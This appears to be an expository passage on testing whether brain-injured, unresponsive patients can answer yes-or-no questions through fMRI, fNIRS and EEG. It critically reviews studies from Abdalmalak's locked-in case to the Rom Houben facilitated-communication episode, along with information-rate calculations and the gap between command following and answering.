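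Research on unresponsive patients has meanwhile concentrated on detecting awareness. *Mapping fMRI research in disorders of consciousness*, which analyzes the keywords of two decades of papers, found that the field focuses mainly on resting-state scans. These can help with diagnosis, but patients can't use them to answer questions because they are given no task to perform. No fMRI study from 2025 or 2026 appears to report a new patient answering questions. *Neural Reconstruction in Disorders of Consciousness*, a review from Owen's group (Kolisnyk, Rankaduwa and colleagues, 2026), still cites the original imagery code when describing how patients have answered in the scanner.

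The review mostly covers a newer technique called reconstruction, in which a computer model uses brain activity to recreate what a person is seeing, hearing or trying to say. The technique has improved quickly in healthy people. *Real-time Reconstruction of Human Visual Perception from fMRI* (2026) reports decoding pictures within about ten seconds of people seeing them, as early as their second visit. But the brain can process a picture without the person deciding anything, so even a good reconstruction is not an answer to a question.

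A reconstruction from brain activity may not show that the person is aware. Kolisnyk and colleagues mention a patient diagnosed as vegetative whose brain showed activity specific to faces. The patient later recovered, and subsequent reports suggest the patient had not consciously seen the faces. The review therefore advises researchers to establish command following before interpreting any reconstruction.

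Reconstructed speech would let a patient say more than yes or no, but it brings back a larger version of the problem with the misspelled words. The models turn noisy signals into fluent sentences by filling in what people usually say, and Kolisnyk and colleagues warn that the model's assumptions could shape what the patient appears to say. They suggest checking that the system produces nothing when the patient is not trying to speak. A yes-or-no code needs the same test, but it leaves much less room for invented content.

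## Yes-or-no answers at the bedside with light sensors and EEG

Patients can't use a scanner to answer questions on the ward, but functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) and EEG equipment can be brought to the bedside. Several groups have used it to ask yes-or-no questions. The signals are usually weaker than a scanner's, so more of the decoded answers are wrong. Both speed and accuracy matter when comparing the methods.

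### How much information an answer carries

Engineers do this by counting bits. A perfectly reliable yes-or-no answer carries one bit, and a less reliable answer carries less. If p is the probability that a decoded answer is right, a yes-or-no answer carries this many bits:

B = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

The formula for B comes from Claude Shannon's information theory. The two terms after the 1 are negative or zero and represent the doubt that remains after the answer. At 90% accuracy they are about −0.14 and −0.33, so B is about 0.53 bits. Dividing B by the number of minutes each answer takes gives the information rate.

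| Chance that an answer is right | Bits per answer | Bits per minute, at one answer every five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| 70% | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |

As an answer becomes less accurate, the information it carries falls much faster than its accuracy. An answer that is right 70% of the time carries only about an eighth as much information as a perfect one. Repeating the question can make up the difference, but slowly. At that accuracy, if the errors are independent, reaching 90% requires asking nine times and taking the majority answer. At five minutes per answer, one question takes 45 minutes.

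The rate can also mislead. A device that answered every 36 seconds with 70% accuracy would have the same rate as one that answered every five minutes with perfect accuracy, but a doctor who had time for only one answer would much prefer the slower device. The formula also assumes that "yes" and "no" are equally likely and that the device is equally accurate for both. It doesn't account for trials with no response.

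### A patient who could confirm his answers

The clearest bedside result with fNIRS comes from a man who had no brain injury. *Single-session communication with a locked-in patient by functional near-infrared spectroscopy* (Abdalmalak, Milej and colleagues, 2017) describes a 75-year-old in intensive care in London, Ontario, with severe Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease that can paralyze almost the whole body. He was on a ventilator and could move only his eyes, by a few millimeters and not consistently from day to day. Before the paralysis became this severe, he had asked the doctors not to sedate him, which allowed the team to test him without sedatives.

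The instrument was a refined kind of fNIRS that sends very short pulses of light into the head and times their return. Light that returns early has passed only through the scalp and skull, but later light is more likely to have reached the brain. In an earlier test on healthy volunteers, with fMRI as the reference, this timing method detected imagined tennis 93% of the time, compared with 64% for simply measuring how much light returned, much as ordinary fNIRS does.

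The man first imagined playing tennis when asked, and one of the four detectors over the motor-planning areas registered it. The team then adjusted the sensors to improve the signal and asked him whether a name was his last name, whether he was in pain and whether he felt safe. He was to imagine tennis for "yes" and stay relaxed for "no". Each question had five rounds of answering and took five and a half minutes, so even a perfectly reliable answer would carry only about 0.18 bits a minute.

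The decoded answers were "yes", "no" and "yes". Immediately afterward, he answered the same questions with his eyes, moving them vertically for "yes" and horizontally for "no" while someone held his eyelids open. All three matched the decoded answers. This is a rare case in which researchers could check an answer about pain, since most patients who need the method have no other way to answer.

Three matches could happen by chance one time in eight, but the signals were clear. The difference between answering and resting was about 5.9 times the background noise for the name and 12.7 times for feeling safe, compared with 1.1 times for pain. The software that turned these signals into answers is less impressive. When the team tested it on 20 recordings from healthy people, 15 of imagined tennis and five of rest, it scored 80%, compared with the 75% it would have scored by labeling every recording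 as tennis.

The "no" is the weakest part of the design because a patient who stays relaxed to answer "no" can look the same as one who has fallen asleep. The 2010 study avoided this problem by using house imagery. The man's eye movements support his "no", and it came between two clear "yes" answers, but another patient might provide neither kind of evidence. Abdalmalak and colleagues also didn't test "no" on a known fact by asking about a false name, because they were short of time and worried about tiring him. They suggest adding a second task, such as imagined navigation, and measuring the response over the parietal cortex, which is shallow enough for the light to reach.

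### An active "no" in healthy volunteers

In *Brain-Based Binary Communication Using Spatiotemporal Features of fNIRS Responses* (Nagels-Coune, Benitez-Andonegui and colleagues, 2020), Sorger's group in Maastricht tried such a code on 18 healthy people. A voice said "yes" to open a ten-second window and "stop" to close it, then did the same with "no". To answer "yes", the volunteer imagined drawing simple shapes during the first window and rested during the second. To answer "no", the volunteer rested during the first window and imagined walking through the rooms at home during the second. Each answer consisted of five such pairs of windows. The two answers differed in both the task and its timing, as in the codes the group had used in the scanner.

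Each volunteer answered six questions, such as whether they had a driver's license. The true answer was "yes" for three questions and "no" for the other three. The researchers decoded 66.7% of the answers correctly using signals from oxygen-rich blood and 58.3% using signals from oxygen-poor blood. An answer that is right two-thirds of the time carries about 0.08 bits of information, a twelfth of what an always-correct answer carries.

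Results differed greatly between people, which the averages don't show. Nine of the 18 got at least five of their six answers right on one signal or the other, and four got all six. Someone guessing would get five or six right about 11% of the time. With two signals per person, luck might produce about four such results among 18 people, but hardly ever four perfect scores. The method therefore seems to work for some people and fail completely for others.

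It also failed to make "no" as readable as "yes". Using measurements of oxygen-rich blood, the researchers recognized 83% of the true "yes" answers but only 50% of the true "no" answers. The decoder reported "yes" twice as often as "no", and 27 of its 72 "yes" results were wrong. So although the researchers recognized more of the true "yes" answers, a decoded "yes" was right less often (62.5%) than a decoded "no" (75%).

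A separate analysis of the pattern across all the sensors reached 75% accuracy after combining the five attempts at each answer. But the researchers included only the windows in which they knew the volunteer was performing a task. They could not do this with a patient, because they would need to know the answer already to tell which windows to include.

Much of the trouble is getting light through the head. Nagels-Coune and colleagues discarded an average of 37% of their light source and detector pairs because the signal was too poor, and in the worst case 13 out of 14. Hair blocks near-infrared light, and melanin, the pigment in dark skin and hair, absorbs it. Kazazian, Kolisnyk and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards the use of functional near-infrared spectroscopy as an assessment tool*, a review from Owen's group, that more sensitive detectors reduce the problem of skin color. Methods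 that time the returning light also seem less affected by skin color.

### Light sensors and patients with brain injuries

That review lists only two studies that used fNIRS to ask questions of patients with long-standing disorders of consciousness. For the first, *Detecting Residual Awareness in Patients With Prolonged Disorders of Consciousness* (2021), Li, Yang and colleagues recruited 42 patients in Beijing and found five who met their strict criteria, all in a minimally conscious state. The patients imagined playing tennis for "yes" and relaxed for "no". Each question took four and a half minutes. The five questions covered whether they understood the experiment, their surname, whether they had children, their father's name and whether a year has four seasons.

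One of them, a 45-year-old man two months after a stroke, answered all five questions correctly. A person guessing would do that about one time in 32. But the correct answer was "yes" to four of the questions and "no" to one, so he would have scored four out of five by imagining tennis every time. If he had imagined tennis whenever he heard "start answering" but drifted off once, there was a one in five chance that the lapse would fall on the "no" question and give him a perfect score.

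The decoding method weakens the result further. Li's team chose which sensors to use by looking for the strongest response to questions whose true answer was "yes". The correct answers therefore influenced how the team read the signals, whereas the analysts in the 2010 study did not know the correct answers. Researchers could not choose sensors this way for a question whose answer they cannot check. A better test would choose the sensors while the patient imagines playing tennis on instruction, then use the same sensors for new questions, about half of them with the true answer "no".

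This man was also clearly responsive. His Coma Recovery Scale-Revised scores show that he consistently followed commands at the bedside and tried to communicate, though not accurately. If the fNIRS answers were real, the sensors gave him a more reliable way to answer than his movements did. That would be valuable, but it differs from finding awareness in someone who shows no signs of it.

A second patient, aged 30, had the lowest bedside score of the five patients and did not follow commands at the bedside. His brain responses indicated "yes" to all five questions, which was the correct answer each time. The responses suggest that he may have been imagining tennis when told to start answering. They are not evidence that he was answering the questions, because he would have produced the same signals if he had imagined tennis every time and ignored what was asked.

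The other study, *Evaluation of residual cognition in patients with disorders of consciousness* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2023), tested nine minimally conscious patients and ten in a vegetative state with a similar code. In the minimally conscious group, blood oxygen rose during questions whose answer was "yes", and patients with higher bedside scores tended to have larger responses. A group average can show that some of these patients were processing the questions in some way, but it can't provide a usable answer from any individual patient.

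Kazazian and colleagues call this work "largely experimental" but argue that fNIRS is the most suitable technology for brain-computer interfaces in these patients. They point out that it is quiet and portable, that it tolerates small movements, and that a cap takes roughly 20 to 40 minutes to prepare and fit. Those are good reasons to keep trying it, but the answers obtained so far don't support calling it the most suitable technology.

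Intensive care adds practical difficulties. In Copenhagen, Zarifkar, Kolisnyk and colleagues asked patients with new brain injuries to stick out their tongue, but asked them no questions (*Near-Infrared Spectroscopy to Assess Covert Volitional Brain Activity in Intensive Care*, 2025). The team excluded 14 of 50 patients because of poor recordings, compared with one of 20 healthy volunteers. When the researchers judged the signals by eye at the bedside, they missed five of the eight unresponsive patients in whom the computer later found activity. A conversation requires reading each answer before asking the next question, so an interface would need to decode the signals automatically and immediately.

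### Answering by paying attention

With EEG, a patient doesn't have to wait for the blood response and can give many short signals in quick succession. Most EEG systems for answering questions use either attention or movement.

The attention design relies on the P300, a small rise in voltage that appears on the scalp roughly 300 milliseconds after a rare event the person is watching or listening for. The response is much smaller if the person ignores the event. One response is too faint to read on its own, so the computer averages many.

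*Complete Locked-in and Locked-in Patients* (Guger, Spataro and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that delivers the events as vibrations, which suits patients who cannot see well. A device on each wrist buzzes occasionally, and another on the shoulder buzzes as a distraction. The person counts the buzzes on one wrist for "yes" and on the other for "no". Both answers take effort, as they do when patients answer by imagining playing tennis or moving around a house.

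The same group then tested vibrations on 12 patients in a vegetative state, in *Assessing Command-Following and Communication With Vibro-Tactile P300 Brain-Computer Interface Tools* (2018). The computer identified the vibration patients were asked to count 38.3% of the time with two devices and 26.3% with three. It was choosing among more than two possibilities, so guessing would have scored well below 50%. According to the review *EEG-based Brain-Computer Interfaces for people with Disorders of Consciousness* (2022), seven patients had a detectable response to the counted vibrations with two devices, and five did with three.

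Only two patients did well enough for the team to ask them questions. One answered four out of five correctly. The other answered six out of ten correctly in one session and seven out of ten in another, for a total of 13 out of 20. Someone guessing would get at least four out of five about 19% of the time, and at least 13 out of 20 about 13% of the time. The two patients may have been answering, but the team would have needed to ask many more questions to show it.

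Sounds can replace vibrations. Séguin, Maby and colleagues (2024), in *The challenge of controlling an auditory BCI*, played "yes" into one ear and "no" into the other and asked people to attend to the word they meant. Eighteen healthy volunteers averaged 86% accuracy. Of seven people with severe paralysis, two with ALS scored 100%, but most of the others did no better than chance. A method that works well in healthy people may therefore not work in patients, even those without the memory and language problems that often follow a brain injury. Another EEG system, described in the review *Disorders of Consciousness, Language and Communication Following Severe Brain Injury* (2025), shows "yes" and "no" on a screen, so people who can't keep their eyes on the screen can't use it.

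### Answering by imagining movement

In the movement design, the patient imagines or attempts a movement while a computer checks for changes in the patient's brain waves. Groups of nerve cells near the motor areas produce regular waves, mainly at 8–12 and 18–26 cycles per second, which change when a person moves or imagines moving. Because the left and right arms involve different parts of the brain, researchers can train a computer to tell one imagined movement from the other. Many people can't produce clear signals at first, so researchers often let them hear how well they are doing.

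*Advancing EEG-based assessment of consciousness and cognition in prolonged disorders of consciousness* (du Bois, Korik and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest recent trial of this approach, which included 42 patients from the UK and Ireland and two healthy volunteers. The researchers used 16 wireless electrodes to test patients in hospitals, care homes and private houses. Families and clinicians helped choose two movements for each patient, such as lifting a weight with the left or the right arm, and tried to avoid movements that depended on injured parts of the brain.

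The patients first imagined the movements on command. Those who passed then practiced with feedback, in which noise or music moved toward the left or right ear as the computer recognized the imagined movement. If the computer misread the patient, the sound wandered or went the wrong way. Patients who continued to the final stage imagined one movement for "yes" and the other for "no". Everyone who reached that stage completed at least nine sessions in all, each lasting one to two hours.

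Each run took 8 to 11 minutes and contained 48 questions, recorded by a caregiver the patient knew. The questions covered the patient's life and situation, simple logic, and numbers and letters. In a run of biographical questions, a patient heard "Is your name…?" once with the right name and once with a wrong one, and had five seconds to answer each time.

| | Vegetative state | Minimally conscious state | Locked-in state (one completely) |
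|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who started | 14 | 17 | 11 |
| Passed the first stage | 8 | 13 | 10 |
| Reached the questions | 6 | 12 | 10 |
| Question runs analyzed | 57 | 112 | 124 |
| Runs in which decoding was significantly better during the answer than before it | 26 (46%) | 51 (46%) | 88 (71%) |

The locked-in patients, who were known to be aware, had the highest share of successful runs of any patient group, and all four runs from the healthy volunteers succeeded. We would expect this pattern if the method measures deliberate effort. Six people with a vegetative diagnosis also reached the questions, which is striking.

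The speed is also remarkable on its face. The patients heard four to six questions a minute. If the computer decoded each answer with 70% accuracy, the rate would be about 0.5 to 0.7 bits a minute, roughly three times the rate of a scanner that decodes one answer every five minutes without error.

The accuracy figures don't justify that calculation yet, because the researchers decoded the answers afterward with a method that required the correct answers to most of the questions. They divided the questions in a run into six groups, trained the computer on five with their correct answers, and tested it on the sixth. They repeated this with many combinations of electrodes, frequencies and other settings, then kept the combination with the highest score at any moment in the answer period. The best of many noisy scores will be high even if the recordings contain no information about the answers.

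Comparing the answer period with the moments before it should correct for some of this. But du Bois and colleagues compared the highest score in the 6.6 seconds of answering with the highest in the one second before it, and the longer period has more chances to produce a high score by luck. The study's figures for individual questions also suggest some inflation. One vegetative and one minimally conscious patient scored 76–78%, and one locked-in patient scored above 80%. But the scores from just before the answers were already 54–65.5%, when a decoder with no information about the answer should average 50%.

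A more basic difficulty is that "yes" always went with a true statement and with the same imagined movement. A patient's brain might automatically react differently to a familiar voice saying the patient's own name than to the same voice saying a wrong one. A computer trained to separate true from false could learn that difference and appear to decode answers from someone who imagined nothing. The 2010 study avoided this problem by using separate localizer scans for decoding, whereas here the computer learned from the questions themselves.

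Surprisingly, patients in a vegetative state scored higher when answering questions than when practicing the same movements on command. When the analysis included only successful runs, they also scored higher than the minimally conscious patients, though the difference was barely statistically significant and only five vegetative patients contributed data. Du Bois's team suggests that familiar voices made these patients more engaged, or that they were more aware than their diagnosis implied. Either may be true, but an automatic response to a familiar voice saying something true would also be strongest while patients were answering questions.

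The researchers argue that the random order and balanced wording of the questions make such explanations unlikely, and that the cues were too brief to account for the lasting differences in the signal. But random order doesn't rule out an automatic reaction to whether each statement is true. To test for this, the researchers plan to swap the code in future studies, so that the left arm means "yes" in half the runs and "no" in the other half. Only a real answer would then switch sides. They also say that nobody has yet tested whether these patients can reliably answer a question on a single attempt, and that averaging repeated answers might allow slow communication.

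### Controlling a tone in intensive care

Jan Claassen's group at Columbia University has worked with patients much sooner after injury. For *Development of a brain-computer interface for patients in the critical care setting* (2021), Eliseyev, Gonzales and colleagues asked 18 intensive-care patients and five healthy volunteers to control a beeping tone by opening and closing a hand while a computer analyzed their EEG. The system was self-paced, meaning that the patient could act at any time instead of waiting for a cue. Such a system might eventually let a patient call for attention as well as reply. Detection is harder, though, because the computer has to check continuously whether the patient is trying to do anything.

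In a newer study, published in *Brain* in 2026, the group tested 41 unresponsive intensive-care patients with brain injuries. The patients attempted hand movements while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity, and a computer turned the recordings into a higher or lower tone. Lenz (2026) reports in *Jeder Dritte im scheinbaren Koma steuert einen Computer mit Gedanken* that about one in three could control the tone. Those patients later recovered more often than the others.

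Attempting a movement may be easier for a confused patient than imagining one, since people ordinarily try to move when asked to. The tone also lets patients hear whether their effort is having any effect. A patient in a scanner has to keep imagining tennis for half a minute without such feedback, and may reasonably give up.

A success rate of one in three is hard to explain by luck. If each patient had a 5% chance of passing without controlling the tone, only about two of the 41 would pass. That chance would be higher if patients had many attempts and needed only one good one, so the result depends on counting failed attempts too. The link with recovery is encouraging, but it may exist because patients with milder injuries both control a tone more easily and recover more often. The link also doesn't show that the patients could have answered questions.

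Small muscle movements could also produce the signal, because an attempt to move a hand can tense muscles without an examiner noticing. This matters for claims about brain activity but less for communication, since a patient who can reliably raise a tone with an invisible twitch could answer with the twitch.

A patient who controls a tone on request is only following a command, not yet answering a question. The headline of Healthcare in Europe's *BCI could help comatose patients communicate* (2026) describes a hope for later systems. Claassen calls the interface "only a first step" in Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *A Brain-Computer Interface May Give Unresponsive ICU Patients a Voice* (2026).

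As a simple next step, researchers could ask a question with a known answer, tell the patient to raise the tone for "yes" and lower it for "no", and have someone who doesn't know the answer read the result. As of late 2026, there appears to be no published report of these patients taking this test.

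## Why some patients follow commands but cannot answer questions

Researchers have found many more patients who can follow commands through brain activity than patients who can answer questions that way. Osborne, Owen and Fernández-Espejo (2015), in *The dissociation between command following and communication in disorders of consciousness*, listed 68 patients who had followed commands in fMRI or EEG studies. They knew of only three who had answered yes-or-no questions accurately in a scanner.

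Those figures make the gap look wider than it is, because researchers never asked most of the 68 patients a question. In the 2010 study, five patients followed commands and the team questioned one. Naci and Owen found three who followed commands and questioned two. A group at Weill Cornell Medical College in New York found three and questioned all of them. Across the three studies, 11 patients followed commands and researchers questioned six. Two of those six, Patient 23 and the man who had been unresponsive for 12 years, gave clearly correct answers. Two of six is a much larger share than three of 68, but six patients are far too few to estimate a rate.

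Some gap between following commands and answering questions seems real, since it also appears at the bedside, where patients answer by moving. Osborne and colleagues cite a group of 52 minimally conscious patients, of whom 33% followed commands and 19% tried to answer questions but did so unreliably. The difficulty therefore can't come entirely from the scanners or from the need to imagine things on request.

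### The swimming experiments

The New York group designed its study to find the point at which patients fail. In *Dissociations between behavioural and functional magnetic resonance imaging-based evaluations of cognitive function*, Bardin, Fins and colleagues (2011) tested 14 healthy people and seven patients with severe brain injuries, ranging from minimally conscious to locked-in. Some of the patients could already gesture or speak, so the researchers could compare what they did in the scanner with what they could do outside it.

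There were three levels, described in NewYork-Presbyterian's *Brain Imaging Provides Window Into Consciousness* (2011), the hospital's own account:

1. **Following a command.** The patients imagined swimming when told to and stopped when told to. The healthy volunteers imagined their favorite sport.
2. **Choosing between two options.** The person heard a question with two possible answers and imagined the same activity in response to the right one.
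3. **Naming a card.** The person saw a face card from an ordinary deck and then heard a list of possible faces or suits. Someone who had seen the queen of hearts, for instance, would imagine swimming after "hearts" and rest after the other suits.

The design has some advantages over the tennis-and-house code. It requires only one kind of imagery, which the person has already produced at the first level, so a failure at the second level can't be due to a second task being harder to imagine. The card question also doesn't depend on memories from before the injury, although the person has to see the card and remember it.

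All 14 healthy volunteers answered accurately. Three patients passed the first level, but senior investigator Henning Voss said the researchers could not "unambiguously establish communication" with any of them.

The most informative failure came from a man who could imagine swimming on command but couldn't use that imagery to answer questions, even though he communicated accurately with gestures. His gestures showed that he could understand questions, retrieve answers and choose between them, and the command task showed that the scanner could detect his imagery. He apparently could not do all of this at once. Bardin's group suggested that imagery takes so much mental effort that some patients have too little left for anything else. This seems plausible for one man, but a fair test would require asking him the same questions several times with gestures and several times with imagery.

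Another patient could speak but failed the first level. From the scan alone, a doctor would have concluded that this patient could not follow a command. Osborne and colleagues offer the simpler explanation that the scan missed the response. About 15% of healthy volunteers show no reliable activity when they imagine movements. At that rate, there is about a two-in-three chance that at least one of seven fully capable people would fail.

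Patients fail brain-imaging tasks far more often than healthy people do. When Bodien and colleagues tested 112 patients who obeyed commands at the bedside, only 43 (38%) showed command following on fMRI or EEG. A patient's failure to answer a question may therefore have the same ordinary causes as a failure to show command following.

Results also vary within one person. One of the New York patients who could imagine swimming on command produced very different brain responses when tested at different times. A patient who understands everything but gives a readable signal in only 70% of scans would usually pass a single command scan, but would give six readable answers in a row only about 12% of the time. Part of the gap between following commands and answering questions could come from needing more successful scans to answer questions.

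### An answer that came one option late

Only one patient in the group, a 25-year-old woman who had had a stroke, had a signal that seemed to contain answers, but her brain consistently responded to the option just after the correct one. For example, if she had seen a heart and the suits came in the order clubs, diamonds, hearts, spades, a response like hers would appear at "spades".

Guessing produces random errors, but to be wrong by the same step each time, a person ordinarily has to know where the right answer is. Bardin, Schiff and Voss (2012) therefore reanalyzed her scans with a different method in *Pattern classification of volitional functional magnetic resonance imaging responses*.

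The first analysis looked for activity in the supplementary motor area, where imagined movement usually registers. The new one used a computer to look for a pattern anywhere in the brain that recurred from one scan to the next. This could help with a damaged brain, where other regions may have taken over some functions. According to NewYork-Presbyterian's *New Imaging Methods Show Challenges of Identifying Cognitive Abilities in Severely Brain-Injured Patients* (2012), the researchers concluded that she had consistently tried to answer both questions, but late.

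Bardin gave two possible reasons for the delay. The stroke might have disturbed the blood flow that fMRI measures, so that her brain responded on time but the signal came late. Or she might have been thinking slowly and started to imagine swimming only after the next option was presented. Her command scans could help distinguish these explanations. Slow blood flow should delay her response to a plain command by about as much as it delays her answers, while slow thinking should delay her answers more. Researchers could correct for slow blood flow by shifting the time window in the analysis, but slow thinking would require longer gaps between the options.

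The researchers explained the delay only after noticing it, which weakens the result. If they accept either the correct suit or the one after it, the probability of success by chance rises from 25% to 50%. With two options, when the correct one comes first, a response to either would count as right. The recurring pattern doesn't entirely resolve this problem, because an automatic reaction to a particular word could also recur whenever she heard it. For a stronger test, researchers could specify the expected delay in advance, ask new questions and shuffle the options. If her signal still followed the correct option by the same interval, it would be hard to doubt that she was answering.

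NewYork-Presbyterian said she could communicate accurately "in her way", which overstates the evidence. The researchers warned that pattern methods are sensitive to noise and can produce false positives. They recommended running the standard analysis first and searching for patterns only if it finds a signal.

### Choosing an action

Answering a question, unlike following a command, requires choosing what to do. Osborne and colleagues studied this kind of choice by scanning 15 healthy people as they made, or only imagined, two movements of the right forearm, sliding it forward and back or lifting and lowering it. Each 20-second block had six movements. In some blocks a voice named every movement, and in others it said only "go" and the volunteer decided whether to slide or lift.

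The researchers left out two volunteers whose scans showed no clear supplementary motor activity during imagery, although both said they had done the task. In the remaining 13, choosing produced more activity than obeying in several frontal and parietal regions. One was the pre-supplementary motor area, which lies just in front of the supplementary motor area and helps people choose between actions. Another was part of the prefrontal cortex that helps keep information in mind. The researchers found no sign that this difference depended on whether people moved or only imagined moving.

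The experiment measured how much more active the brain is when a person chooses. It did not compare success rates for following commands and answering questions. A free choice between sliding and lifting has no wrong answer, and video confirmed that the volunteers moved and kept still when they were supposed to.

Severe brain injuries often disrupt the networks that link frontal and parietal regions. Osborne and colleagues suggest that some patients may have enough of these networks left to obey a command but not enough to choose a response. Their study included no patients, though, and they note that researchers still had to compare the brain damage of patients who can only follow commands with that of patients who can also answer questions.

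The task also differs from answering a question. The volunteers made six choices in 20 seconds and had to keep track of their sequence, whereas a patient who answers by imagining tennis or the house chooses once and sticks with it. But the volunteers did not have to understand a question or recall a fact. Choosing may be the main obstacle for some patients and a minor one for others.

Researchers could use a version of this task with patients. After the localizer scans, they could ask a patient to imagine either playing tennis or walking through their house, whichever the patient likes, and to keep to that choice. Brain activity that clearly matched one of the two would show that the patient can choose a response and sustain it. If that patient then failed to answer questions, the researchers could look for the problem in language, memory or knowledge.

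### Finding out what went wrong

Passing the localizer scans narrows the possible causes of a failed answer but rules out none of the usual ones, because a question can be harder to hear, understand or remember than a command.

Scanners are loud, and a patient may miss the question. If the patient still hears the cue word "answer", the scan may show no answer or a guess. Researchers can play the question while the scanner is running and check whether the brain's speech areas respond. No response would suggest a hearing problem or faulty headphones. The sedated volunteers also had a normal response, so one shows only that the sound got through.

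Impaired language is harder to recognize. A patient can follow "imagine playing tennis" by recognizing the word "tennis", but "Is your father's name Thomas?" also requires working out whose name is in question. Someone who understands only fragments might give clear answers but be right about half the time, or say "yes" to everything. Researchers could start with a rule that doesn't require interpreting sentences, such as imagining tennis after hearing the name of an animal and the house after hearing the name of a tool. A patient who can do this can use a code and respond to the meanings of words. If the patient still can't answer full questions, the grammar is a likely cause, and researchers can try shorter questions.

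A patient who forgets the question partway through might respond clearly in the first answer periods and show no response in the later ones. A patient who forgets which task means "yes" and swaps the two will answer every question clearly but wrongly. Guessing is as unlikely to produce six wrong answers out of six as six right ones, so a perfectly wrong score is a reason to explain the code again and repeat the test. Researchers could also repeat the question and the whole code before each answer period. This reminder doesn't reveal the correct answer because it mentions both tasks, and if the answers improve, memory was probably the problem.

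A patient can also sincerely give a wrong answer. A man who has lost his memory of the years before his accident might deny having a daughter who was born in those years. His signals would be clear, and his mistakes would cluster around one period of his life. Asking about a playing card avoids this problem because the patient learns the answer a moment before the question. Someone who gets the card questions right and the family questions wrong can communicate but has lost some memories.

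A patient's brain may also respond in an unexpected area, or to only one of the two tasks. Some patients show the expected activity when they imagine walking through their home but not when they imagine a movement, in at least one case probably because of damage to motor areas. If imagining tennis means "yes" and imagining the house means "no", researchers could detect such a patient's "no" but not their "yes". Separate localizer scans for each task should reveal this before the questions begin, so that researchers can replace the task that doesn't work.

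A patient who falls asleep will also show no response, but there is no reason to expect this more often with one answer than the other. Researchers can check for sleep by recording EEG in the scanner. They can also give a simple command just after the question, though a patient who obeys it could still have slept for a few minutes beforehand.

A decision not to answer is the hardest cause to identify, and it is one possible explanation for Patient 23's silence on the sixth question. Even if a patient answers other questions but never answers a particular one, that question may be too difficult. Researchers would need to compare it with an equally complicated question that nobody would mind answering. It would be better to let the patient refuse openly. A third task, such as mental arithmetic, could mean "I don't want to answer", but the patient would have to remember one more thing. Asking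 permission first ("May we ask you about your family?") needs no new task but requires another scan.

All of these tests have to fit into the time before the patient tires. With scans of five minutes each, a team could spend most of an hour investigating a single failure. The most useful tests for the time they take are probably giving a command right after a failed question and then repeating the question with a reminder of the code. These check for sleep and forgetting, and neither requires new equipment.

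### What a correct answer shows about understanding

A patient may answer a question correctly with less understanding than it appears to require. Patient 23 had to understand the code, but he could have answered both questions about his father's name correctly by judging only whether each name sounded familiar. Researchers could have tested this by asking whether his father's name was the name of his brother, since familiarity would suggest "yes" when the correct answer was "no".

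Changing the word order of a question is another way to check comprehension. "Is your father older than your brother?" and "Is your brother older than your father?" contain the same words but have opposite answers. A patient who reliably answers such pairs correctly is using grammar as well as recognizing words. Few of the questions researchers have asked unresponsive patients test this.

The usual bedside scales were designed to diagnose consciousness and give only a rough idea of what a patient can think about. Aubinet, Murphy and colleagues (2018), in *Brain, Behavior, and Cognitive Interplay in Disorders of Consciousness*, argue that these patients also need neuropsychological tests. They describe five patients and a newer test, the Cognitive Assessment by Visual Election, in which patients choose answers with their gaze. The test could help researchers avoid asking about things a patient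 no longer recognizes. Patients who can't control their gaze would have to choose by mental imagery instead.

Weighing a complex question is much harder than recognizing an object or a name. To answer "Would you want this operation if it meant another year in hospital?", a person must hold a condition in mind, imagine two futures and compare them. Doctors can sometimes detect a misunderstanding by asking patients who speak to explain the choice in their own words, but a patient who can only signal "yes" or "no" cannot give that explanation. Researchers can break the question into smaller ones, ask the opposite version to see whether the answers agree, or use an fMRI test of reasoning, but each addition makes the session longer.

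A patient who fails factual questions may still be able to answer other kinds. Osborne and colleagues note that correct answers depend on abilities such as memory for one's own life and knowing where one is. A patient who believes he is at home may deny being in a hospital but still know whether his leg hurts. Asking for his father's name is therefore a poor test of whether he can report pain. A closer test would be to touch his hand or foot and ask which one was touched, because he would have to notice and report a sensation in his own body, and the researchers would know the correct answer.

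## Testing the channel on questions with known answers

Researchers usually measure how often the channel is right on questions with known answers, then assume it is about as accurate on questions whose answers nobody can check, such as those about pain.

Either step can fail. The measured accuracy may be too high because the team asked too few questions or the people reading the answers already knew the correct ones. Or the accuracy may hold for questions about names and places but not for questions about pain. The case of Rom Houben, a Belgian man whose typed messages became world news, shows what can happen when people trust a channel before anyone has tested it properly. He used a keyboard rather than a brain scanner, but the test that exposed the problem works for both.

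### Rom Houben's typed messages

Houben's brain went without oxygen for several minutes after a car accident in 1983, and doctors diagnosed a vegetative state. More than 20 years later, Steven Laureys, who also led the Liège half of the 2010 study, saw what he took to be signs of consciousness on PET scans, another kind of brain imaging. In November 2009, the international press reported that Houben could express himself in whole sentences.

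The method used with Houben was facilitated communication, in which a helper supports the patient's hand over a keyboard and tries to feel and strengthen tiny intended movements. Members of SKEPP, a Belgian skeptics' organization, pointed out in Skeptical Inquirer (2010) that controlled experiments had repeatedly shown that the helper was doing the writing. In video footage, Houben hardly looked at the keyboard, and in some clips his eyes were closed.

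According to Medical Xpress (2009), Laureys told reporters he had checked by sending the speech therapist away and showing Houben some objects, which Houben named when she came back. That is the right kind of test. But three months later, in KPBS's *Story Of Book-Writing Coma Patient Debunked* (2010), Laureys said the helper might have been in the room when he held up his car keys, which prompted the first word Houben typed for him. The two accounts conflict, and a record of who was present at each trial would have settled the matter.

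On February 4, 2010, a delegation from SKEPP took part in a new test with a different helper. The helper left the room while the delegation showed Houben a large printed word and read it aloud several times. When she returned, the typing produced a real word, but the wrong one. The same thing happened with a simple drawing. The testers then hid the keyboard from the helper in the middle of an answer, and the typing turned to gibberish and soon stopped. Later, one of Laureys's assistants played words to Houben through headphones, so that only he could hear them, and he typed none of them correctly.

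Laureys's own results agreed. In Der Spiegel's *Rettung für die Verschütteten*, Dworschak (2010) reported that Houben heard a word or saw one of 15 objects while the therapist was away, and that he never typed the correct answer. Der Spiegel had quoted Houben the previous November, and Dworschak told readers that the quoted words were not Houben's.

The SKEPP test is convincing because ordinary conversation through the keyboard went smoothly both before and after the failed trials. Sleepiness doesn't explain Houben's failure to name the drawings, since it should have disrupted the conversation too. The messages made sense only when the helper knew what to write and could see the keys.

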